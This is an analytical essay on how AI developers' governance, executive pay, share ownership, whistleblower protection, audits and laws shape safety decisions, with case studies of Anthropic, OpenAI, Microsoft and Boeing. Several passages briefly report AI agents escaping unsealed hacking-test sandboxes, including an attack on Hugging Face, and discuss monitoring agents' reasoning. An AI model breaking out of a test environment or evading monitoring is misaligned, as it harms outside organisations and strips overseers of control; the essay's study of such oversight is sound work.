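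These warnings inform investors, but they also protect Anthropic, because a shareholder who buys after reading them will find it harder to claim later that the company misled him. They show that Anthropic has reserved the right to make a costly choice, but not that it will make one. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, in order to look like a normal company. He also understood Anthropic to mean that it wouldn't slow down alone.

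Anthropic cites its decision not to build image and video generators, which would have sold well, as an example of restraint. It wanted the computing power for its "research and safety priorities". But research also produces the models that earn Anthropic its money, so an ordinary company might have made the same choice to concentrate on its best product. Withholding Mythos is a better example. Gadinis told NPR that the trust and the founders agreed on that decision, and made it when "they felt they were leading the pack". The decision therefore didn't test what happens when the trust and the founders disagree, or when Anthropic is behind its competitors.

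Anthropic also presents its culture as a competitive advantage. It describes a "low-ego, truth-seeking environment" in which "frontier AI capability and safety are mutually reinforcing". In terms of the multitask problem, it is claiming that work on output makes safety work easier. If that were always true, Anthropic would hardly need a trust, because the most profitable choice would also be the safe one. The warnings elsewhere in the filing cover cases where work on output doesn't help safety.

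### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI has already had the kind of conflict that Anthropic's structure is meant to settle. In 2023 a nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors had no duty to make money for shareholders. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had helped design this arrangement. That November the board dismissed him after concluding that he was "not consistently candid". According to Fried and Reiter, safety was apparently part of the reason.

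OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but almost no support for doing so. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Microsoft, the venture capital funds and staff who held valuable shares pressed for Altman's return, and he was reinstated five days after his dismissal. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, left the board and later wrote that companies' self-regulation would prove unenforceable under "the pressure of immense profit incentives".

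A board can't run an AI developer without its researchers, and no charter can make them stay. If nine in ten leave together, the directors still control the company's name, computers and existing models, but they lose most of the people who could build the next model or make it safe.

Fried and Reiter argue that directors appointed to protect a mission can hurt both the investors and the mission by doing too much, whereas critics usually worry that they will do too little. Besides OpenAI, their example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it let independent directors overrule the parent company to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they wouldn't renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. After boycotts, lawsuits and a loss of billions in market value, Unilever gave the Israeli company everything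 it needed to keep selling there permanently. At OpenAI, they argue, the dismissal nearly wiped out the investors, and the researchers said to care most about safety eventually left to start rival companies. They think OpenAI may well be less safe as a result.

Two cases are weak evidence for this conclusion. Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever settled their disputes privately for about twenty years before one went wrong, so the arrangement failed less often than that dispute suggests. OpenAI's crisis also may not show how a dispute over a model would go, because the directors removed a popular leader and gave the staff only a vague reason. If they had instead delayed one release for three months and shown everyone the test result behind the delay, employees might have complained but stayed.

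The kill switch that Fried and Reiter recommend would make directors more cautious about provoking investors. This suits investors, who lose most when directors intervene too much. For everyone else, the worse mistake may be a board that allows the release of a model it recognizes as dangerous, and directors are more likely to allow it if they can be sacked for refusing.

### OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring

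In October 2025, OpenAI's business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which still controls the business. According to Fried and Reiter, the foundation appoints every director of the company and can veto major transactions, and its Safety and Security Committee can block anything the company does that relates to safety and security. The company also has an internal Safety Advisory Group, a separate body whose recommendations OpenAI's leaders can reject.

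OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, to accept its restructuring, and it made commitments to them in return. Under the most important one, directors deciding questions of safety and security must ignore investors' interests and consider only the mission, which is to ensure that very powerful AI benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's directors must give some weight to shareholders' financial interests even when they are discussing a dangerous model. OpenAI's rule is therefore stricter on paper, and it is backed by a commitment to two public officials.

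In practice the directors have a good deal of discretion, partly because someone has to decide which questions are about safety. OpenAI didn't treat a flattering personality as a reason to block a launch until the GPT-4o update went wrong, and a board that regarded flattery as a matter of product quality could have weighed it against revenue. Directors who consider only the mission can also find reasons to pursue commercial success. If they believe humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead, then losing customers to a careless rival harms the mission, and they can approve a launch without considering investors. Anthropic used much the same reasoning when it dropped its pledge to pause.

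All but one of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they supervise. They therefore know more about the business than outsiders would, but they are unlikely to notice as foundation directors what they missed as company directors. The foundation also owns a large stake in the company, so it grows richer when the company does.

The commitments could also change. If the structure makes it hard for OpenAI to sell shares at a good price, an expert quoted by Fortune (2026) wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. But investors may not mind the structure, since Anthropic's unusual structure didn't prevent a record listing.

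### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have nothing comparable above them. Google put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in the prospectus for its 2004 listing, but it had no legal force. Google's founders and Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, hold shares with extra votes, as Anthropic's founders now do. Founders with enough votes can ignore shareholders who ask for more safety as well as those who ask for more profit. Meta resisted for years when shareholders wanted it to do more about children's safety, according to Reuters, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims on the subject.

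xAI is a partial exception. Concerns about AI safety also influenced its original structure, as Fan and Nguyen note in an article on how AI start-ups organise themselves. It started in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but had given up that status by May 2024. It now belongs to SpaceX, whose own stock-market listing left power concentrated in Elon Musk's hands.

Any of these companies could still delay a model. Meta delayed one of its Muse models in 2026, and Zuckerberg cited safety and security. But none of them has anyone with a legal duty to consider the public, or a body outside management that can replace directors who don't.

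### What ownership can't supply

Control that investors can't take away makes a costly delay easier. Anthropic's founders can hold back a model for a year without losing a vote, so they can't credibly blame shareholders if they rush one out. This protection is valuable because a chief executive who gave up a year's growth at most listed companies would soon lose their job.

The share classes do not make the founders want to use this freedom. They have fortunes in Anthropic shares, although they have pledged 80% to charity, and they fear losing their lead to people they trust less. They could feel both pressures even with 50.1% of the votes. Sarah Kreps, who studies technology policy at Cornell, expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly". She also worries that people in Silicon Valley are so sure they are helping humanity that they may not ask how to measure that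 help.

Directors also need to know about a problem before they can act on it, and the problems in 2026 started far below board level. The OpenAI Foundation's committee had the power to stop the hacking tests before the agents attacked Hugging Face, but could have used it only if somebody had told it there was a problem. At Anthropic, neither the trustees nor the safety and risk committee could have asked for the contractor's sandbox to be closed, because nobody there knew it was open. An engineer who notices something odd has probably never met a trustee, and whether she reports it depends on what her manager will think of her for doing so.

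## Pay, promotion, staff and computing power tied to safety

Engineers are more likely to report something odd if their managers welcome such reports, and managers are more likely to welcome them when their own pay and budgets depend on dealing with them. Microsoft has tried to create this incentive and has gone further than most software companies, though only after a government panel publicly criticised its culture.

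### Microsoft's security bonus

In 2023, Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's email service and read the messages of senior American officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks for the US government, concluded in spring 2024 that the break-in was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. In his testimony to Congress that June, *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (2024), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted all the board's criticisms. He quoted a message in which the chief executive, Satya Nadella, told every employee to "do security" when it conflicts with another priority, such as releasing new features.

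From 1 July 2024, a third of the individual performance part of each top executive's bonus depended only on cybersecurity. A committee of directors judges this using both figures and opinion, and an outside party gives it a separate assessment of the company's progress. Smith said that for all other employees, security would become a compulsory subject in their twice-yearly reviews with their managers and would count towards their bonuses.

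A third sounds like a lot, but it is a third of one part of the bonus, and the bonus is a small part of an executive's pay. The figures that Microsoft gave its shareholders in 2025 imply these targets for Nadella:

| Part of Nadella's pay | Target | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | Nothing |
| Bonus, financial part (70%) | $5.25 million | Revenue and operating income |
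| Bonus, security (10%) | $0.75 million | The directors' assessment |
| Bonus, other individual work (20%) | $1.5 million | Products, customers and culture |
| Stock award | $50 million | Revenue growth, adjusted for returns to shareholders |

Security therefore determined about 1.25% of his target pay. The figure was about 1.8% for Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, whose bonus depends more on individual performance.

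The directors gave Nadella 140% for security out of a possible 200%, so that part of his bonus came to $1.05 million. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, affected his pay much more. It grew by 34.58% that year against a target of 36.76%, and Microsoft paid out 85.52% of the target amount for that measure. Each missing percentage point of growth reduced the payout by about 6.6% of the target amount. Azure counts for 35% of the stock award, and each year's results feed into three overlapping awards. If all three had a target of $50 million, one percentage point of Azure growth was worth nearly $1.2 million, more than the $1.05 million Nadella would have lost by scoring zero for security.

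Directors can also cut an executive's pay outside the formula. After the review board's report, Nadella proposed reducing his own bonus, and the directors lowered it from $10.66 million to $5.2 million, according to Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting* for 2024. That cut was more than five times what the security part of the formula paid him the following year. But his total pay for 2024 was still $79.1 million, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*. The other four executives listed in the notice, including Smith, received their bonuses in full.

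### What Microsoft has to show for it

The directors' scores give little indication of whether security improved. Nadella's average for individual performance was 151.67% in the year when the review board criticised the company, and again the next year, when security had its own score. Microsoft justified the 140% security score mostly by describing its efforts, such as assigning the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security and helping more than 700 rural hospitals. It also claimed "quantifiable progress" in six areas, but the explanation of Nadella's score gives no figures for it.

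Microsoft's separate progress reports contain more that an outsider could check. In the first, published in September 2024, Microsoft said it had removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive customer environments, any of which an attacker might have used to get in. By April 2025 it considered five of its 28 security objectives nearly complete. These are real improvements if the figures are right, but Microsoft chose the objectives and measured its own progress.

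In July 2025, hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing product, after the company's first fix proved incomplete. A researcher had demonstrated the problem in May, but the mass break-ins began just after the scoring year closed on 30 June. One bad flaw doesn't prove that the programme failed, since Microsoft sells many products and the world's most capable hackers attack them. But the timing shows how easily a serious failure can go uncounted in annual bonuses when it spans two scoring years.

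In June 2024, Microsoft postponed the launch of Recall, a feature that regularly photographs a user's screen, after outside researchers found that the stored images were poorly protected. Recall was meant to help sell a new line of computers, so the delay had a commercial cost. But the delay came before the new bonus formula took effect, and while the company was under heavy public criticism, so it can't be credited to the formula.

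Nadella's pay fell by about $6 million in the most recent year, to $90.6 million. Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella* attributed the drop to falling revenue from Xbox, the games business. The 2025 stock award gave a 15% weight to Xbox growth and none to security.

For ordinary engineers, the reviews could matter more than the executives' formula, because a manager's opinion also affects promotion. They could equally become a formality in which everyone writes that they take security seriously. The best test would be to compare the careers of people who delayed a product over a security fault with those of colleagues who shipped on time.

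### Boeing after the door-plug accident

Boeing gave safety a much larger share of its bonuses. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway blew off one of its 737 MAX 9 aircraft in flight, but nobody died. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. Workers at the factory had opened the panel to repair nearby rivets, and nobody had recorded the removal, so no inspector knew to check the bolts.

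In March, Boeing changed how it calculates annual bonuses:

| What the bonus depends on | Before | After: commercial aircraft staff | After: defence and services staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial results | 75% | 40% | 75% |
| Operations | 25%, including safety and quality among other goals | 60%, all safety and quality | 25%, all safety and quality |

A worker who installs door panels has little influence on Boeing's cash flow, so the new formula at least rewards something closer to the job. It is a bigger change than Microsoft's, although the annual bonus is only part of the incentive for senior executives, who also hold Boeing shares. The formula's effect is hard to separate from other events in 2024. The American aviation regulator also limited how many 737 MAX aircraft Boeing could build, which gave the company less reason to rush, whatever its bonuses rewarded.

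The weights also don't show how Boeing measures safety. If a company bases 60% of a bonus on safety but counts only accidents, it will rarely have a reason to withhold the money.

### Why a clean year proves so little

When serious incidents are rare, a company that pays its head of safety a bonus for a year without one would usually pay it whether or not that person had reduced the risk. Suppose an AI developer has a 1% chance each month of a serious incident, such as its agents breaking into another company. Its chance of a year without one is about 89% (0.99^12). If a new head of safety halves the monthly risk to 0.5%, that chance rises to about 94%.

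Even a long clean record is weak evidence of low risk. If directors initially thought a monthly risk of 1% and one of 0.5% equally likely, one clean year should raise their confidence in the lower figure from 50% to about 52%. Ten clean years would raise it only to 65%, and few chief executives stay in their jobs, or AI models in use, for that long.

The incentive is weak for the same reason. Suppose the bonus for a clean year is $1 million. The table shows how much a manager gains on average by halving the risk:

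| Monthly chance of an incident | Clean years before | Clean years after halving the risk | Average gain to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88.6% | 94.2% | $55,000 |
| 0.1% | 98.8% | 99.4% | $6,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.88% | 99.94% | $600 |

The reward shrinks as the harm gets rarer, and the rarest harms are often the worst. If halving the risk means missing a launch date worth $100,000 to the same manager, she loses money in every row by being careful. A company could raise the bonus to compensate, but it would then be paying enormous sums mostly for luck.

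A bonus of this kind can also discourage people from reporting what goes wrong. If a whole crew loses its bonus when one member reports an injury, her colleagues have a reason to ask her to keep quiet. The US Government Accountability Office looked into such schemes in 2012 and found little research. The experts and industry officials it consulted thought that rewarding low injury rates might discourage reports, but they were less worried about rewards for particular behaviour, such as suggesting improvements. The case against injury bonuses rests more on expert judgement and common sense than on good measurements, partly because hidden injuries are hard to count. The American workplace safety regulator has since warned employers that withholding a bonus because someone reported an injury can count as illegal retaliation.

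An AI developer has an additional problem, because it may not discover an incident unless somebody looks for it. Anthropic found its four break-ins only by searching old test records. If its managers had been due a bonus for a year without incidents, they could only have lost money by ordering those searches.

### Paying for tests, reports and repairs

Companies can instead reward work that reduces risk, without waiting to see whether an accident happens. By the end of a quarter, a manager can see whether an evaluation team completed 20 planned tests or 40, how many faults staff reported, and how many they fixed.

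Microsoft has adopted some of this reasoning. Smith compared its plans to the methods Japanese carmakers used in the 1980s to build their reputation for reliability, in which every worker helps find and remove defects. He wanted the company to reward employees for finding, reporting and helping to fix security problems. Such rewards suit security because faults are common even when disasters are rare. A large software company has thousands of faults a year, enough to show whether a team is improving.

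Paying for counted work brings back the multitask problem, in which staff neglect whatever isn't counted. Engineers paid for each fault they report can split one problem into five reports or concentrate on trivial faults. Evaluators paid per test can choose tests they know they can finish quickly. A company can limit this by having a second person grade the faults by severity, and by paying for a repair only after someone has tried and failed to break it again. Both checks take experienced people's time, and neither helps with dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

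Small, definite checks are the easiest to reward. A company can require someone to sign a statement before each hacking test that the test network is sealed, and tie pay to the number of tests that began without a signature. Staff fully control whether they do this, so a high number would reflect poor work rather than bad luck.

Companies can also take back pay they have already awarded. Microsoft has a policy of doing this to executives after misconduct or a correction to its accounts. An AI developer could apply the same rule to an executive who hid a worrying test result before a launch. The rule would cover failures discovered years after the bonus was paid, and it wouldn't punish a manager who reported the result honestly, even if the launch later went badly.

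### What Anthropic pays its executives for

Dario Amodei earned $17.96 million in 2025, about $13.3 million of it in shares and options. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*, Anthropic told investors that it pays its executives mostly in equity to keep them at the company and align their interests with long-term shareholder value. To receive his 2025 share award, Amodei has to stay in his job, and the registration for Anthropic's stock-market listing had to take effect, according to Financial Express. Anthropic's 2026 awards to its top executives have similar conditions.

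These accounts of the prospectus mention no safety measure, and neither does *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*, a Reuters comparison of technology executives' pay published in The Straits Times. The condition about the listing is common in private companies, but it gave the executives a personal reason to want the listing to go ahead.

The strongest financial incentive comes from the share price. In June 2025, Amodei received 992,500 options to buy shares at $2.38 each, which Anthropic valued at about $4 million. At the closing price of $97.17 on the first day of trading, they were worth about $94 million. A bonus for passing safety tests would have to be very large to provide a comparable incentive.

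Boards can attach unusual conditions to pay. The Straits Times reports that SpaceX has promised Elon Musk special voting shares if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars. A condition about containing AI agents would be easier to verify than the Mars condition. OpenAI has published no prospectus, so outsiders know little about what its executives' pay depends on. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he held no equity in the company. That would remove one financial motive for putting commercial targets first, though a chief executive without equity can still want his company to outperform its competitors.

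Vas Narasimhan is well placed to add a safety condition to executive pay at Anthropic. He is one of the two members of its safety and risk committee and also chairs the committee that oversees executive pay, according to Financial Express. Under a policy adopted in September 2026, outside directors like him will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in shares, so about three-quarters of their basic pay will depend on the share price. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, gets a fixed fee, which is sensible because the trust exists partly to resist pressure from the share price.

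### Shareholdings worth millions or billions

Anthropic's other employees own shares worth about $17 million each on average, so an expected 5% fall in the share price would cost the average holder $850,000. An evaluator who thinks her test result will delay an important model knows roughly how much the delay could reduce her savings and her colleagues'.

A large financial stake in the company can affect an employee's judgment even if she is honest. Test results are often ambiguous, and she may find the reassuring interpretation more convincing. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard told NPR that such large stakes could influence how staff approach decisions about risk. Sarah Kreps of Cornell thought making so many employees multimillionaires would raise "the temperature and egos and sense of stakes" inside the company.

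Shareholdings could also have the opposite effect. People with several million dollars can afford to resign on principle, which is much harder for someone with a mortgage and no savings. Shareholders also lose money if Anthropic causes a disaster. Amodei argued at the listing that the money had put the company in a stronger position and "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". That is plausible for the company, which can now more easily afford a long delay, but it doesn't show how shareholdings affect individuals' judgement.

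How easily employees can sell their shares matters too. In 2025, when Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion, it let people with at least two years' service sell back up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Those who sold became less dependent on the next model's success. Making staff hold their shares for years keeps them dependent on it, but also means they will still own the shares when a hidden fault comes to light. The better choice probably depends on the job. It makes sense for executives who decide on launches to hold shares for a long time, while model testers might do better work with higher salaries and fewer shares.

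### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give 80% of their equity to charity. Each has a stake of more than $20 billion, so if they keep the promise, each will have about $4 billion left. The pledge removes most of their personal gain from a higher share price, which makes greed a less convincing explanation for their decisions.

A founder who plans to give away most of his shares still has an interest in a higher price. If he had a $20 billion stake and planned to give away 80% of it, a 10% fall in the share price would mean he lost $400 million of the part he meant to keep, more than 20 times Amodei's pay for 2025. The charities would lose $1.6 billion. A founder who cares about those charities might mind their loss more than his own, and could feel that launching on time was the generous thing to do. Someone who intends to spend the money on preventing disease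 or making AI safer may want growth as badly as someone who intends to keep it.

The founders also have a reason not to sell their shares too quickly. Reuters reported that the company can remove a founder from Founder LLC, the founders' voting company, for selling too many. This keeps control with people who have a lot to lose, which investors usually like, but those people must also decide whether to accept a fall in the share price for the sake of safety.

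### Computing power and people

A company also shows its staff what it values by how it divides computers and engineers between teams. Safety researchers need a lot of computing power to run experiments on large models, and the chips they use are unavailable to product teams.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than humans, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team within days, saying it would integrate the work into its other research.

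Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. According to TIME, he also said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and OpenAI needed a "cultural change". Altman acknowledged that the company had "a lot more to do". Leike moved to Anthropic later that month. Unnamed people told Fortune that the team had never come close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests.

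OpenAI made the promise publicly, and nobody disputes that it disbanded the team. It's less clear how much computing power the team received, because OpenAI never published a figure. Leike may have overstated the shortage, since most research leaders think they need more computers and he was about to join a competitor. But he described a specific shortage, and OpenAI could have disproved it by publishing the figure.

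The promise was also weaker than it sounded, because it covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not what it would buy later. If the company's computing power then grew tenfold, the same allocation would be only 2% of the total. A commitment that grows with the business is more useful. OpenAI's new monitoring is closer to this, because it uses more computing power as people run the models more. In 2026, OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Managers could still reduce that share by monitoring less, so the company would need to publish it regularly for outsiders to notice.

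Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers and other staff to security, reliability and privacy in spring 2026. That is a little under 3% of the 5,300 people it employed by November, and a larger share of the smaller staff it had in the spring. Anthropic's figure is easier to believe than Microsoft's "equivalent of 34,000" engineers, which presumably adds up fractions of many people's time. Microsoft also hired 1,600 more security engineers in the year to June 2024 and planned 800 more posts for the following year. Those are better figures because they count whole jobs.

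Experienced engineers moved to safety work have an advantage over new hires because they already know how the products work and where earlier shortcuts might have left weaknesses. But an engineer who built her reputation by launching products may worry that preventing problems will do less for her career. If the first promotions after such a move go to engineers who stayed on product teams, others will be reluctant to volunteer next time.

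Extra staff also help only with the work they are assigned, and Anthropic's security drive overlooked its contractors' hacking tests.

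## Authority to stop work, protection for objectors and outside checks

People who find a fault need someone who can stop the work. At the largest developers, that power belongs mostly to executives who are also responsible for revenue.

### Who decides at a release gate

A developer's safety framework says who must approve a model before release. The table follows OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the approval rules that Anthropic adopted in October 2024, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025:

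| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assembles the evidence | Staff, in reports on abilities and safeguards | Staff, in similar reports | Staff, in a "safety case" arguing that the risk is acceptable |
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers and outside experts | No separate adviser named |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Company councils, such as the AGI Safety Council |
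| Where staff can complain | Through a policy on raising concerns | Anonymously, to the responsible scaling officer | No route named |
| Who can overrule | The board | Nobody named, though the board and the trust are told | Nobody named |

Anthropic has since rebuilt its policy around regular risk reports. METR has reviewed several of them, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

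Of these three frameworks, only OpenAI's names people outside management who can reverse a decision. Neither OpenAI's board nor the board's Safety and Security Committee is publicly known to have used that power to stop a release. At Anthropic, Jared Kaplan became responsible scaling officer in 2024. He is hard to push aside because he is a co-founder, but he also holds a very valuable stake in the company.

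Under any of these rules, a product manager can't approve her own launch, which is a useful safeguard. However, an evaluator who thinks the chief executive has misjudged the evidence has little recourse. She can report that the company broke its framework, but none of the three frameworks describes a formal way to appeal a decision that followed the rules.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looks like a release gate working, though the reasons it gave don't show who made the decision. Release gates also come too late to prevent some accidents. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only the finished model couldn't have caught it. Apollo, which tests models for deception, has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the deeper testing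 itself, but the dates support it.

### The three lines of defence

Large companies in other industries often divide responsibility for risk among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. The people doing the work and their managers handle its risks from day to day. Risk or compliance specialists set rules for the first group and check that it follows them. Internal auditors test whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board instead of the chief executive.

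An auditor could have caught Anthropic's unsealed test environments. The team running the hacking tests was responsible for doing them safely, and a risk department could have required written proof that each sandbox was sealed. An auditor would then have picked ten past tests, asked to see the proof, and noticed that it didn't exist, even without knowing anything about hacking.

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argued for such auditors in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). He wrote that they could find risk practices that don't work, tell directors about risks without going through the executives, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He conceded that audits slow work down, that executives can capture the auditors, and that an audit helps only if the auditor can recognise a bad practice. The last problem is serious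 in AI because few people can judge whether a test for deception is sound, though many more could check whether anybody ran it.

Schuett and colleagues also surveyed experts from AI companies, universities and civil society in 2023. Of the 92 people they approached, 51 replied, and 98% of those agreed at least somewhat that developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous abilities and accept outside audits. Agreeing didn't commit respondents to anything, and the researchers had chosen whom to ask. The survey is mainly useful as a record of how widely experts accepted outside audits three years before Anthropic gave outside evaluators desks.

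Few outsiders can make a developer create an internal audit department. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have one, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, does not. These departments traditionally focus on accounts and financial controls. No developer has publicly credited internal audit with delaying a model.

### From silence agreements to whistleblowing policies

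Auditors and directors learn little from staff who are afraid to talk. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take back shares. The company dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

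In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They wanted companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism, support open criticism, and let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

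The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other channels have failed. The other requests were easier to accept. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and Anthropic's framework promised not to use contracts to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Publicity forced OpenAI to change its exit terms, but only after someone risked a great deal of money to reveal them.

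### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Its research leaders said an investigation had found a more serious breach of trust than the three admitted. They also said that OpenAI doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns and forgives mistakes made in good faith. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* printed their statement in full.

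The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quoted public posts in which the researchers gave their side. Korbak wrote that a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but that the manager gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said he had been told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked trade secrets, which he denied.

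In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three said they feared that their dismissals would discourage former colleagues from speaking freely. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The disagreement may therefore be partly about whether he removed enough.

Outsiders can't settle this, since OpenAI hasn't shown its evidence and the researchers naturally describe their own conduct favourably. OpenAI may also have had both motives, since a company can discover a real breach of its rules and still enforce them more strictly against people it finds troublesome. A fair test would compare this case with how OpenAI has treated employees who shared similar material with a supplier or customer.

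Whatever the motive, colleagues who don't know which message broke the rules may decide not to send any. OpenAI could reduce this fear without publishing the evidence. It could tell staff exactly what they may discuss with METR, and have the Safety and Security Committee review the dismissals and announce whether it agrees with them.

In a similar earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also worked on safety, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He later said he had shared notes on safety with three outside researchers after removing a sensitive detail, and that he had previously annoyed executives by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied dismissing him over the memo. Two disputed cases don't establish a pattern, but an employee deciding whether to email an outside researcher is likely to know about both.

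### What California's SB 53 protects

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to punish employees for reporting that the company is breaking SB 53 or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The employee must reasonably believe what they report, and the law protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage.

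The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to directors. If the company punishes her for reporting, she can sue. If she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove that it would have taken the same action without the report.

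SB 53 doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist, or an engineer outside the safety teams who sees something alarming, although California's general labour law may help the engineer if she reports a crime. The act doesn't cover contractors either, so an employee of Irregular who noticed an open internet connection in one of Anthropic's tests couldn't rely on it. Many worrying faults are also too small or uncertain to count as a specific danger of catastrophe.

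Korbak's conversations with METR would probably not have counted as protected reports, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. His internal warnings about monitoring might have counted if he could link them to a specific catastrophic danger. No court has yet ruled on how far the law would protect someone in his position.

### Laws, a code and an accord

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers to promote a "healthy risk culture". Its examples include leaders who set the tone, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, freedom to challenge decisions, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. The code also asks each company to make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for checking that its risk management works.

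Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. But the EU's AI Act is binding whether or not a company signs, and the code is one way to show compliance with it. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. Anthropic's maximum fine would be about $2 billion if it kept earning revenue at its third-quarter pace. The Commission would have trouble fining a company for its culture alone, since the code lets companies choose from a list of possible signs of a healthy safety culture. It hasn't publicly forced a developer to delay a model over its safety culture.

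Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, so a developer can't satisfy the law just by publishing a framework and reporting on itself. Because the audits are a legal duty, a company can't drop them when a launch date gets close. No developer has publicly changed a release because of an audit, and an audit may achieve little if the developer chooses an undemanding auditor or the auditor checks only that documents exist.

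On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells assessments of this kind, said the accord had a "giant loophole" (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm could gain from stricter rules, but it is reasonable to ask who audits the auditors.

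OpenAI says the outside assessments it announced in November support its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes from this that political pressure forced the company to act. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because Altman had promised such assessments 17 days before he signed the accord.

Courts may prove a stronger check. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company's culture puts growth and fast model development ahead of "safety and accountability", according to ITPro. He counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. These are allegations, and the court has not yet ruled. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages, which are the best evidence of why staff let dangerous tests continue.

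### Evaluators inside the companies

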